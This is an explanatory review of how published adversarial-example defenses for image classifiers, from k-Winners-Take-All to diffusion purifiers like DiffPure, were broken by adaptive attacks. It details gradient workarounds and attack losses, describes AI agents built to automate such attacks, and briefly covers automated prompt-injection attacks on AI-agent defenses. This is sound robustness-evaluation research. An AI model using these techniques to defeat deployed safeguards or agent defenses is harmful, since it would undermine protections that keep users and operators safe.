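| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Detects images that are unusually close to or far from an error | CIFAR-10 | – | 0%, none detected |

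Most of the inventors had tried an adaptive attack, but not all. The papers on the sparse Fourier transform and the softmax replacement contained none, and EMPIR's inventors had run only standard gradient attacks on their ensemble.

### Simple attacks on the whole defense

Tramèr's team describes six recurring themes and a rule that applies to all of them, which is that an attack should be as simple as possible. Their own attacks were consistently simpler than those the defenses' designers had tried. A tester can usually find out why a simple attack failed, but a complicated one can fail for many reasons at once.

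The first theme is to attack the full defense, or a function close to it. The sparse Fourier transform defense compresses images before classifying them. Its inventors repeated an old mistake by computing adversarial digits on the bare classifier, then passing them through the compression step, after which most of them no longer worked. The compression is differentiable, so the 2020 team only had to rewrite it in software that computes gradients automatically. Carlini and Wagner's existing attack then needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with about 15 on a network with no defense. The original claim of robustness was also implausible because earlier research had found that changing 25 pixels can be enough to make people read a different digit.

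Two other evaluations included the defense in the attack but mishandled its randomness. Mixup inference blends each image with randomly chosen ones and averages the network's scores. The original attack on it computed several adversarial versions of an image separately and then averaged them. If each separate attack fails, their average is unlikely to do much better. Tramèr's team instead differentiated through the whole blending step and drew new images each time. This reduced accuracy to 43.9%, only slightly above the same network's 42.5% without blending.

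ME-Net's inventors attacked it with BPDA but took only one random draw per step. Averaging the gradient over 40 draws, as in EOT, lowered accuracy from 35% to 15%, and from 50% to 32% for the adversarially trained version. The same network design with adversarial training alone keeps over 40%, so adding ME-Net made the network less robust. The 2020 evaluators suspect that the attack used during training was too weak, as with thermometer encoding in 2018.

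A complex defense may also have one part that matters far more than the rest. The generative classifier computes four terms for each class, and the team found that only one varied much between classes. Running PGD on that term alone cut accuracy below 5%, before the team had tried to evade the defense's separate detector.

Sometimes the only problem is that the attack stops too early. Nothing in the diverse ensemble hides its gradients, but its inventors had run PGD for just ten steps. The team kept improving the attack on the same network:

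| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| As first published | 48% |
| Step size three times larger | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three random starts per image | 7% |
| A different attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and moves back towards the original | 5% |
| That attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

The inventors had also tested two attacks closely related to PGD, but these tend to fail whenever PGD does. Testing many attacks is therefore weak evidence of robustness if they all search in much the same way.

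"Turning a Weakness into a Strength" shows how complexity hinders an attack. This detector rejects an image if random noise changes the network's answer too much, which suggests that the image is barely misclassified. It also rejects one if gradient descent needs too many steps to change the answer, which suggests that the network is suspiciously confident. Its inventors attacked it with a four-term loss and used BPDA for two of the terms. The team thought gradient descent was unlikely to satisfy all four at once.

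The attack ran PGD, without a combined loss, to get an adversarial image that the network misclassified with high confidence. It then searched along the straight line between that image and the original, moving closer to the original when a point failed the confidence check and away from it when a point failed the noise check. The line usually contained a point that passed both checks, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0% with no detections.

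### A loss whose maximum means success

An attack with exact gradients can run for long enough and still fail because it is maximizing the wrong loss. The 2017 and 2018 studies had mostly dealt with losses that are hard to maximize. Tramèr's team found many that wouldn't guarantee a misclassification even at their maximum. They call a loss *consistent* if a higher value always means a stronger attack.

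Asymmetrical adversarial training is the clearest example. The defense has one detector per class, each of which gives the image a score $h_i(x)$, and in one version the class with the highest score wins. To attack this version, the inventors maximized the highest score among the wrong classes:

$$L(x') = \max_{i \neq y} h_i(x').$$

Suppose the correct class has a score of 5 and the best wrong class has 2. If the attack raises both by 10, the loss climbs from 2 to 12, but the correct class still wins by 3. The attack has used up part of its budget and achieved nothing. What matters is the difference between the scores, so the team chose a target class $t$ and maximized

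$$L_t(x') = h_t(x') - \max_{i \neq t} h_i(x').$$

This becomes positive exactly when the target class has the highest score. From then on, the attack raises only the target's score, so that the defense doesn't reject the image for low confidence. They tried each wrong class as the target and kept the best result, and accuracy fell from 55% to 37%.

In the other version, an ordinary classifier chooses the class, and only that class's detector checks the image. The inventors' attack rewarded a high score from any wrong class's detector, including detectors the defense would not use. Rewarding only the relevant detector reduced accuracy from 30% to 11%. The remaining accuracy, 11% here and 37% in the first version, may well reflect real robustness. The detectors show no sign of gradient masking, and doubling the number of steps and restarting the attack ten times lowered accuracy by only one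 percentage point.

An attack can succeed even with an inconsistent loss. EMPIR decides by majority vote among three networks, so an attacker only has to fool two of them. The team knowingly used a cruder loss that averaged the three networks' probabilities, and accuracy still fell to 1.5%. When an attack succeeds, its loss needs no justification, because anyone can check the images it produced. Consistency matters when an attack fails and the tester wants to count that failure as evidence of robustness.

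### k-Winners-Take-All

In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) deliberately hid the gradient. They suggest that accurate networks may always have adversarial examples, and ask whether a defender could make these "evasive rather than eliminated".

In most image networks, a neuron passes on its value if it is positive and passes on zero otherwise. Xiao and colleagues replaced this rule with one that compares all the neurons in a layer and keeps only the $k$ largest values:

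$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest values,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If a layer has the values 3.0, 2.9 and 1.0, and $k = 1$, the next layer receives 3.0, 0 and 0. If the second value rises by only 0.2, the next layer receives 0, 3.1 and 0 instead. In a deep network, one such switch can cause others in every later layer.

They proved that in a wide enough layer with random weights, even a small change of direction in the input almost certainly changes the set of winning neurons. Training still works, because the loss changes much more smoothly with the weights than with the input. They expected BPDA to fail, since an attacker would need a smooth approximation at every layer, and the errors would accumulate.

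Tramèr's team first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 40. The loss jumped around, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by luck. A plot of the network's scores near one image showed why. Within a change of 0.1% to the input, the scores stay roughly constant over a tiny distance, jump, and stay constant again, so the gradient is accurate only up to the next jump.

A function of one variable shows how misleading this can be. Suppose the loss is

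$$L(x) = \lfloor 10x \rfloor - 2x,$$

where $\lfloor\cdot\rfloor$ means rounding down. Between jumps the loss falls with a slope of −2, so a gradient attack that wants to raise it moves left. But the loss also jumps up by 1 every 0.1, so over longer distances it rises by 8 per unit. Averaging the gradient over a thousand nearby points would still give −2, because the gradient never registers a jump. Comparing two distant values does work. Since $L(0.85) = 6.3$ and $L(0.25) = 1.5$, the slope between them is $4.8/0.6 = 8$.

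The team did much the same with images. The standard estimate of this kind draws random noise $\delta_j$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ and compares the loss on opposite sides of the image:

$$g(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2 M}\sum_{j=1}^{M/2} \delta_j\,\big[L(x+\delta_j) - L(x-\delta_j)\big].$$

They used $M = 20{,}000$ noisy points and set $\sigma$ to 8/255, the size of the whole perturbation budget, so that the comparison spans many jumps. (The formula in their paper sums gradients at the noisy points, but this is probably a misprint, because they describe the method as a black-box attack that uses finite differences.) With 100 steps, the attack needs about two million evaluations per image. Accuracy fell from a claimed 13.1% to 0% for the ordinary network, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

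The attack that worked against this defense needed only the network's outputs, so an attacker who could query the model but not see its weights could have used it too. Differentiating through the defense is the wrong approach, however carefully the tester does it.

Xiao and colleagues had tested their network against attackers without access to the weights, but only with transfer attacks, which they considered the strongest such attackers could use. Tramèr's team disagree, because two networks of the same design can differ a lot internally after separate training, and even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. Such an attack can hardly refute the 50% accuracy claimed for k-Winners-Take-All.

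In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) warn that robustness to white-box attacks doesn't imply robustness to black-box ones. This is true of particular attacks, but robustness to any attacker who has the weights does imply robustness to one who can only query the model, because someone with the weights can also query it. A white-box evaluation that includes only gradient attacks is therefore incomplete.

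They also asked whether defenses that fail against white-box attackers might still help against weaker ones. They queried nine defenses for labels, trained a substitute network on those labels and attacked the substitute. Seven of the nine improved on an undefended network by less than 25%. Four of the nine also appear in Tramèr's study: k-Winners-Take-All, The Odds are Odd, error-correcting codes and ensemble diversity.

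### The Odds are Odd

The inventors of "The Odds are Odd" started from the observation that noise affects adversarial images more than ordinary ones. Their detector looks at the network's lead, meaning the logit of the predicted class $y$ minus that of another class $i$. It compares the lead on the image itself with the average lead on noisy copies:

$$\text{score}_i = \underbrace{z_y(x) - z_i(x)}_{\text{lead on the image}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[z_y(x+\delta) - z_i(x+\delta)\big]}_{\text{average lead with noise}}.$$

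If noise removes too much of the lead over any other class, the detector rejects the image. Some invented numbers show why this catches the usual attacks:

| Image | Lead on the image | Average lead with noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| From PGD | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| From an attack that makes the smallest change | 0.5 | −5 | 5.5 |
| From PGD averaged over noise | 60 | 40 | 20 |

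PGD keeps changing the image after the network makes a mistake, so the wrong class's lead becomes abnormally large. Carlini and Wagner's attack stops as soon as the network makes a mistake, so noise easily restores the right answer. The inventors had also combined PGD with EOT to find images that stay misclassified under noise. This preserves the lead under noise but doesn't stop it from growing too large, and the detector still caught most of the attacks.

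That attack differentiated through the network and averaged over the noise, as the 2018 advice would suggest, but it used the wrong objective. Maximizing the usual loss makes an image look as wrong as possible, but this detector only accepts images that look normal.

Tramèr's team therefore picked an ordinary image $x_t$ from another class and used PGD to copy its logits:

$$\min_{x'}\ \|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2.$$

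An image with the same ten logits as the target gets the same label and has the same lead. Matching the logits fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the images. A version of the detector that uses ten kinds of noise and needs more computation caught 10%. The team then averaged the matching loss over noisy copies to keep the logits close to the target under noise as well. The detection rate fell from the claimed 71.4% to 0%, which is below the detector's false-alarm rate on real photographs.

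EOT thus failed with one objective and succeeded with another. Matching a real image is useful against detectors in general, because any statistic a detector computes from the matched values will also look normal. The team also used this approach against the generative classifier, copying the features the defense computes from an image, and the attack succeeded every time.

This approach may be limited against adversarially trained networks, because earlier work had found it hard to make such a network produce another class's logits within a small perturbation budget. Tramèr's team leave open how well the detector would do on top of one.

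### A step that does nothing

The error-correcting-code defense uses several networks that each predict one bit. Every class has a codeword, so "cat" might be 0110 and "dog" 1100. The defense combines the predicted bits and picks the class with the closest codeword. Each network learns a different way of dividing up the classes, and the hope was that an attacker would struggle to fool enough of them at once.

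The inventors reported nearly 40% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, which no defense can truly achieve. With pixel values from 0 to 1, that budget lets an attacker turn every image into the same gray square. The network must then give every image the same label, which is correct for only about a tenth of them if there are ten equally common classes. The inventors had cited the plot showing this result as evidence against gradient masking, because accuracy fell steeply as the budget grew.

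Tramèr's team found the cause in the code. It squashed each network's output to a value between 0 and 1, took the logarithm and fed the result into a softmax, and the attack's loss then took another logarithm. In effect, the defense applied a function that does nothing:

$$g(y) = \log(e^y) = y, \qquad g'(y) = \frac{1}{e^y}\cdot e^y = 1.$$

This is harmless mathematically, but a computer evaluates the steps one at a time. If $y = -120$, then $e^{y}$ is about $10^{-52}$, which the computer rounds to zero, as with defensive distillation. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, and the backward pass multiplies $1/0$ by $0$, so the gradient is undefined when it should be 1.

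Backpropagating through every line of this defense produces a useless attack. The team deleted the squashing step and the extra logarithm, and replaced the cross-entropy loss with Carlini and Wagner's difference of logits, which reduced accuracy from 57% to under 20%. They then got it below 5% by targeting each of the nine wrong classes, restarting each attack five times, and keeping any successful image that PGD produced along the way, not just the last one.

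Deleting part of the defense doesn't make this attack oblivious, because the deleted steps don't affect which class the model predicts. A better rule is therefore to backpropagate through a function close to the full defense, rather than always through the full defense itself. The tester still has to run the finished images through the original code.

The softmax replacement usually produced one logit near 0 and the others near −200, which reminded the team of defensive distillation. Dividing the logits by a constant, the 2016 remedy for that defense, lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%. The network classifies an image by checking which of ten fixed points its features are closest to. When the attack directly minimized the distance to a wrong class's point, accuracy fell below 0.5%.

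### Can a program adapt the attack?

No single attack would have beaten all thirteen defenses, so Tramèr's team conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". They say that no automated tool, however sophisticated, will ever evaluate defenses comprehensively. They base this on an informal rule that, for any given attack, someone can build a non-robust defense that stops it.

That is a strong argument against relying on a fixed attack, but a weaker one against a program that examines each defense and designs a new attack for it. Someone could build a defense to confuse such a program, but they could also build one to confuse a human expert.

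*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* by Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) was an early attempt at such a program. They noticed that experts reuse the same building blocks, and turned these into a set of options for a computer to search. The program first tries removing layers of the defended network or replacing their gradients, as in BPDA. It then looks for a good combination of attack, settings and loss. Finally, it adds attacks on the images that the network still classifies correctly.

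They tested it on 24 defenses against AutoAttack, a widely used suite of four fixed attacks. On ten of them, the search found adversarial examples for an additional 3 to 51 percent of the images. For two of the defenses, they compare the program's attack with the one that Tramèr's team had designed by hand:

| Defense | AutoAttack | Automated search | Attack designed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 5.40% | 2.31% | 0.16% |
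| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | 6.25% | 3.07% | 0% |

The experts' attacks were still slightly stronger than the program's. The program broke k-Winners-Take-All even though Yao and colleagues had excluded the black-box method that had broken it before. Its results depend heavily on computing time. On an adversarially trained k-Winners-Take-All network with a perturbation budget of 4/255, accuracy under the program's attack was 63.56% with a limit of 3 seconds per image and 17.70% with a limit of 30 seconds. Yao and colleagues say that the program automates only part of the work and that experts will still have to invent new kinds of attack.

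### AI agents as attackers

A language model that can read code and run experiments isn't limited to a fixed set of attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such agents can automate adaptive attacks. Carlini and Tramèr, who had earlier said that this couldn't be done, both worked on the benchmark.

The benchmark has 75 defenses for image classifiers. The team searched 612,495 papers and found 211 distinct defenses with public code, but most of the code no longer ran, even after a few hours of work. That left 51 implementations from 46 papers. The other 24 come from a Google self-study course, in which experts had rewritten published defenses to be as clear as possible. The team compares these to "capture the flag" (CTF) exercises, the puzzles that security researchers train on.

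For each defense, an agent receives the code, optionally the paper, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and has to return altered versions of those images. The agent breaks the defense if accuracy on the altered images is less than half of the clean accuracy. The result is easy to check because it doesn't matter how the agent found the images.

General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defenses. The team then built an agent that works through four steps, much as a person would:

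1. Get the defense to run on an image and return probabilities.
2. Make that computation differentiable.
3. Try a single gradient step, to see whether the gradient is any use.
4. Extend this to a full iterative attack.

The March 2025 preprint reported results for five models. That July, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) published a version at ICML, also called *AutoAdvExBench*, with a newer model and a combination of several agents.

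| Attacker | Version | Course exercises broken | Research code broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Both | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March preprint | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | ICML | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | ICML | 87% | 37% |

The preprint is inconsistent about the 13%. It also gives the count as 6 of 51, which is 12%, and as 9 of 51 in a caption. By any of these figures, the same model did far better on tidy code than on the code researchers release.

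Much of this gap comes from difficulty running the defenses' code rather than from designing attacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research defenses to run in the required form, made 22 of them differentiable, found a useful gradient for 13 and broke 11. Half of its 40 failures were therefore defenses it never got running in that form. No model in the preprint broke any of the 16 defenses written in an old version of the TensorFlow software library, mainly because the models kept calling functions that this version doesn't have.

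The later failures are more relevant to the claim from 2020. In one case, the agent gave a non-differentiable step a made-up gradient that added up the pixels. When a defense obfuscated its gradients and the iterative attack stalled, the agent never worked out the right remedy. Giving a model the published paper describing a successful attack on the defense didn't help much either. In early 2025, agents could carry out a standard attack on a defense that didn't obstruct it, but they were poor at diagnosing why an attack had failed, which is most of what Tramèr's team did by hand.

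Even a perfect agent wouldn't score 100%, because the collection includes some adversarially trained networks, and the best of these probably keep more than half of their clean accuracy under any known attack. Gradient-free search alone can break many of the defenses, so a break doesn't show that the agent adapted its attack. The preprint's agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, so a researcher could easily run one before publishing.

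These figures are now old. The benchmark's public results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and *Auto-ART* still quoted the preprint's 75% and 13% in April 2026. The best single agent's result rose from 21% to 30% in only four months, and better coding models overcome obstacles like outdated software libraries. Current agents would very likely break more than 37% of the research defenses, but the published results don't show how many more.

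Two 2026 papers on attacks against language models suggest the same. *Claudini* describes AI agents that devised attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones, although the agents did significantly worse without a library of earlier methods to build on. *AutoDojo* automates adaptive attacks on defenses against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Its attacks succeeded far more often than fixed ones against many of the ten defenses tested, though some defenses remained effective.

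Automated adaptation can still fail for reasons unrelated to the defense. *APEX* (2026), which proposes another defense for AI agents, tried AutoDojo with one model and found that it barely improved on the original attacks. The paper left this setting out of its adaptive tests rather than presenting the result as evidence of robustness, because an attack that adds so little pressure is a weak test of a defense. It says the setting needs different attack strategies.

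## Cleaning images with diffusion models, 2022 to 2026

Like Defense-GAN before them, many defenses from the early 2020s run a long computation on every test image. Some try to clean, or "purify", the image before classifying it, and others adjust the network to suit the image. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, attacked nine of these defenses on CIFAR-10 and measured a lower robust accuracy for each than its inventors had reported. Four of the nine made an already robust classifier slightly worse, and the defended systems took 2 to 518 times as long to classify an image.

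Two teams had made an easily missed mistake when testing their defenses. They ran AutoAttack on the bare classifier and passed its output to the defended system. When AutoAttack can't fool a model, it returns the original image by default. The bare classifiers had gone through adversarial training and resisted most attacks, so most of the supposedly adversarial images were unchanged originals.

One of the nine defenses, ADP by Yoon and colleagues, adds noise to an image and removes it in ten steps with a neural network. Yoon's team had reported 69.71% robust accuracy under BPDA, with the identity function as the stand-in for the purifier. But every step of ADP is differentiable, so BPDA was unnecessary. Croce and colleagues differentiated through the steps, averaged over 200 random draws, and measured 33.7%. A graphics card can handle ADP's ten steps, but its best-known successor takes a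 hundred.

### DiffPure

A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used existing models of this kind for a defense called DiffPure:

1. Add a moderate amount of random noise to the input.
2. Remove the noise with the diffusion model.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

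Write $x$ for the input and $\varepsilon$ for fresh random noise. The first step computes

$$x_N = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\varepsilon,$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much of the input remains. The second step applies the diffusion model $N$ times,

$$x_{i-1} = D_i(x_i, z_i) \quad \text{for } i = N, N-1, \dots, 1,$$

where $z_i$ is a little more random noise and $x_0$ is the purified image. On CIFAR-10, $N$ is 100 and $\alpha$ is about 0.9. The added noise then has a standard deviation roughly five times as large as the biggest change that an attacker may make to a pixel under a budget of 8/255.

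The noise DiffPure adds should hide the attacker's pattern but leave the object recognizable. Nie's team proved that adding noise always brings the distribution of adversarial images closer to that of ordinary ones. The theorem doesn't establish how close the two get at the amount of noise DiffPure uses, and too much noise erases the object as well.

DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. The best network of the same size adversarially trained without extra data kept 65.24%. DiffPure also works with any existing classifier, though classifying one image takes about 10 seconds instead of 0.06.

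Nie and colleagues also found that robust accuracy was only 39.86% when the denoising steps used no random numbers, although clean accuracy was slightly higher than with them. They took this as a sign that randomness makes the defense stronger, but in hindsight it could also have meant that randomness made their attack weaker.

### Why the gradient doesn't fit in memory

The end-to-end gradient of DiffPure is a product with one Jacobian for each denoising step:

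$$\nabla_x L = \sqrt{\alpha}\; J_N^{\top}\, J_{N-1}^{\top} \cdots J_1^{\top}\; \nabla_{x_0} L.$$

Software computes this from right to left, starting with the last denoising step. To multiply by $J_i^{\top}$, it needs the values that every layer of the diffusion model produced in step $i$. It therefore has to keep the values from all hundred steps, so memory use grows in proportion to $N$. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, could fit at most 20 steps into 40 gigabytes.

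BPDA with the identity avoids the problem by leaving out all hundred Jacobians, which is reasonable for a defense that barely changes ordinary images. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares several purifiers and finds that blurring and JPEG compression stay close to the identity, while diffusion models make larger, structured changes even to clean images.

Nie's team used the adjoint method, which treats the denoising as a differential equation. Solving a second equation from the purified image back to the noisy one gives the gradient. It also reconstructs the intermediate images, so the attacker doesn't have to store them. The gradient would be exact if the steps were infinitely small. Nie's team tested the method on a one-dimensional example with a known answer, and the error shrank with the step size. This is only weak evidence that the method is accurate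 for a neural network that processes whole images.

Lee and Kim proposed computing the attack's gradient through a surrogate process, a shorter version of the defense that fits in memory. It removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. The attacker then tests the resulting adversarial images against the full defense.

Checkpointing gives the exact gradient. The attacker runs the purifier forwards and stores only the image and the random noise at each step. On the backward pass, the attacker recomputes one step at a time from the stored image, multiplies the gradient by that step's Jacobian and discards the layer values. This saves memory because a stored CIFAR-10 image is only 3,072 numbers, far fewer than the values inside the network, but the attack takes longer because every step runs twice. *ADBM* (2024), which judged earlier tests of DiffPure insufficient, combined checkpointing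 with many attack steps and many random draws.

The two-coordinate classifier from the start, whose gradient is $(4, 3)$, shows how these methods differ. Suppose a purifier takes 100 steps, each of which shrinks the first coordinate by 3% and leaves the second alone. Together, the steps multiply the first coordinate by $0.97^{100} \approx 0.048$. A surrogate that takes ten steps, each shrinking the first coordinate by 30%, multiplies it by $0.7^{10} \approx 0.028$.

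| Method | Gradient | Angle from the correct direction |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA with the identity | (4, 3) | 49.5° |
| Surrogate with ten steps | (0.11, 3) | 1.5° |
| Checkpointing | (0.19, 3) | 0° |

The surrogate gets the first component wrong by 40%, but its direction is almost perfect. The adjoint method would also do well here, because the Jacobian is the same everywhere. In a real purifier, the Jacobian depends on the image at each step, and the adjoint method has to reconstruct those images by running the denoising in reverse. Purification pulls different images together, so reversing it pushes them apart. In this example, reversing the purification turns an error of 0.01 in the first coordinate of the purified point into an error of 0.21 at the start. Lee and Kim say only that the adjoint method depends on the quality of the numerical solver, but this error growth may be part of the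 reason.

### One defense, three robust accuracies

Lee and Kim attacked DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with three ways of computing the gradient, keeping the classifier and the budget of 8/255 the same. Robust accuracy was 81.45% with BPDA, 74.38% with the adjoint method and 46.84% with the surrogate.

They found similar gaps for three other purifiers. GDMP is a diffusion purifier that also pulls the image back towards the input at each step. DISCO, a non-diffusion purifier, uses a neural network to predict each pixel's clean color from its surroundings.

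| Defense | BPDA | Gradient through the defense or a surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.45% | 46.84% |
| GDMP | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| ADP | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| DISCO | 47.18% | 0.00% |

The ADP figure agrees closely with the 33.7% that Croce's team had measured a year earlier.

Evaluating a defense with a weak gradient can also lead to wrong conclusions about which design choices help. GDMP's guidance is meant to keep the purifier from changing the image too much. Lee and Kim tested it with two similarity measures and also removed it entirely.

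| Pull towards the input | Clean accuracy | BPDA | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Mean squared error | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| Structural similarity | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

Pulling the purified image back towards the input raises clean accuracy, and under BPDA it appears to reduce robustness very little. The surrogate attack shows that it removes most of the robustness. This makes sense because the input contains the attacker's changes.

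Nie's team had also reported, using the adjoint method, that putting DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained classifier made it more robust. Lee and Kim used gradients through a short purifier and found the opposite. One network's accuracy under attack was 69.03% without purification, 58.24% with it, and 52.97% when the purifier added more noise. The attacker could exploit the purifier as well as the classifier, as with Gu and Rigazio's autoencoder in 2014.

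The choice of attack also matters. With the surrogate gradient, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack but 46.84% under ordinary PGD with 200 steps and 20 random draws per step. This may be partly because AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails. An image altered by PGD can still be misclassified on the next random draw even if it has been classified correctly so far, whereas an unmodified image seldom will be.

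### Mistakes in the exact gradient

By 2024, several teams were using checkpointing to attack diffusion purifiers, so their gradients should have been exact. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, in *DiffBreak*, a paper for the conference NeurIPS 2025, examined the existing attacks and found five problems:

1. Most attacks averaged the gradient over only 10 to 20 random draws. In a test on one image, the average kept getting more stable until about 64 draws.
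2. The diffusion model takes the current time as an input, and a popular software library rounds this time differently from ordinary code. The recomputed steps then differ slightly from the original ones. Over DiffPure's hundred steps, the error grew as large as the gradient itself, which is no better than a gradient of zero.
3. Recomputed steps need the same random numbers as the original ones. In plain DiffPure this hardly matters, but it can matter if the denoising also depends on a randomized pull towards the input.
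4. In GDMP, the input affects the result both as the starting point and through the pull at every step. Earlier code followed only the path from the starting point. The pull is itself a gradient, so differentiating it takes second derivatives, which standard software doesn't keep by default.
5. An attack called DiffHammer ran the purifier in small steps but computed the gradient as if the steps had been larger.

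The rounding error is the most alarming of these, but its effect on earlier results is uncertain because Kassis and colleagues say only that other teams "likely" used the library.

They fixed all five problems and repeated earlier tests under the original scoring rules. The earlier figures in the first three rows come from *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu et al., 2024), and those in the last two come from the DiffHammer paper.

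| Defense | The attack succeeds if | Earlier | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | one draw on the final image fails | 62.11% | 48.05% |
| DiffPure | any of 20 draws on the final image fails | 56.25% | 30.86% |
| GDMP | any of 20 draws on the final image fails | 40.97% | 10.55% |
| DiffPure, larger classifier | any of 10 draws fails at any attack step | 36.91% | 17.19% |
| GDMP, larger classifier | any of 10 draws fails at any attack step | 31.05% | 7.03% |

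The scoring rule is the same within each row, so better gradients probably explain most of the difference, though the attacks and the sampled images also differ.

On DiffPure, however, the corrected gradient did no better than Lee and Kim's surrogate when only one draw counted. *DiffBreak* lists robust accuracy as 48.05% under its own attack and 48.28% under the surrogate. But 48.28 is exactly Lee and Kim's average of 46.84 plus their standard deviation of 1.44, so on average the surrogate lowered accuracy slightly more. *DiffAttack* (2023) had already reached 46.88%. The corrected attack used only 10 steps, though, compared with Lee and Kim's 200.

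The exact gradient makes the attack slightly stronger than the surrogate does when everything else is equal. Kassis and colleagues ran the same attack with each gradient and took a majority vote over ten draws. DiffPure kept 43.75% accuracy against the surrogate and 39.45% against the exact gradient, a difference of 11 images out of 256. That improvement is real but small next to the 28 points that Lee and Kim gained by replacing the adjoint method.

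In *DiffBreak*, Kassis and colleagues also prove that an attack with correct gradients steers the purifier's own output towards images that the classifier gets wrong. This undermines the idea that a purifier is a fixed filter, safe because it outputs only natural-looking images, which a classifier handles well. The proof doesn't show how far an attacker can steer the purifier within a given budget, which only experiments can measure.

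### MimicDiffusion

MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the denoising, so none of the attacker's pixels enter the purifier directly. MimicDiffusion reported 92.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to a good classifier's accuracy on unmodified images.

The input affects the output only through the guidance, so code that leaves out the guidance path gives no useful gradient. Kassis and colleagues included the second derivatives and ran AutoAttack with 128 random draws. Robust accuracy fell to 2.73% when a single misclassified draw counted as a successful attack, and to 25.78% under a majority vote.

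The drop from 92.67% to 25.78% better measures how much the gradient inflated the robustness figure, because a majority vote is usually more lenient to the defense than a single draw. The further 23-point drop comes from the stricter scoring rule. Under a majority vote, MimicDiffusion did worse than the simpler DiffPure, which kept 47.72% in a test with a larger classifier and the same number of draws.

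### When has a randomized defense failed?

DiffPure may classify the same image correctly on one draw and wrongly on the next. A tester therefore has to decide what counts as a failure, and this can change the result as much as the gradient does. Kassis and colleagues attacked both defenses with corrected gradients under several rules. (The tests with 128 draws also used 128 to compute each gradient, and the others used 10.)

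| The attack succeeds if | DiffPure | GDMP |
|---|---|---|
| a single draw fails | 35.16% | 8.59% |
| any of 10 draws fails | 17.19% | 7.03% |
| any of 128 draws fails | 17.58% | 5.47% |
| most of 10 draws fail | 39.45% | 16.80% |
| most of 128 draws fail | 47.72% | 32.81% |

DiffPure's robust accuracy ranges from about 17% to 48% with the same defense and gradient method. The range is wider with BPDA, from 32.81% when one failure in ten draws counts against the defense to 72.27% under a majority vote. A paper could therefore report low robust accuracy for DiffPure even if its attack used a very poor gradient.

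The argument for counting any failed draw is that attackers can try again. If a filter blocks a spammer's message, the spammer can send it a thousand more times, and only one copy has to get through. DiffPure as published purifies each image once, so even a small chance of failure adds up over repeated attempts. More generally, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that randomness makes a deployed defense less secure than a deterministic version, and they advise designers to avoid it when possible.

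Kassis and colleagues conclude that a randomized purifier shouldn't rely on a single random draw. They propose that the defender purify each image many times and take a majority vote, which makes a lucky draw much less useful to the attacker. On their hardware, purifying a CIFAR-10 image 128 times in parallel takes about 27 seconds, compared with 5 seconds for purifying it once.

Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, argue that stopping an attack the first time a purified image is misclassified can make the attack look stronger than it is, because the image may have failed by chance. In an example they plot, the loss at the first failure was much lower than it became later in the attack, so the network was only barely wrong. They instead save the image from the end of the attack, or the one with the highest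 loss, and purify it 50 more times with fresh random numbers. They then take the label from the classifier's average output.

Using more draws makes the measurement more stable. In three attacks on the same 60 images, robust accuracy was 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33% with one draw, and 55.00%, 56.67% and 58.33% with 50. It can also change how effective an attack appears. When Du and colleagues reran *DiffAttack* and checked its images this way, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 61.57%, compared with 46.88% in the original paper.

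Some arithmetic supports their objection. Suppose the defense gets an image wrong in 0.5% of draws. The chance of at least one failure in ten draws is about 5%. But *DiffBreak* checks ten draws at each of up to 100 attack steps and stops at the first failure. Even if the attack never raised the error rate above 0.5%, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 draws would be over 99%, so the rule would almost certainly count the image as broken.

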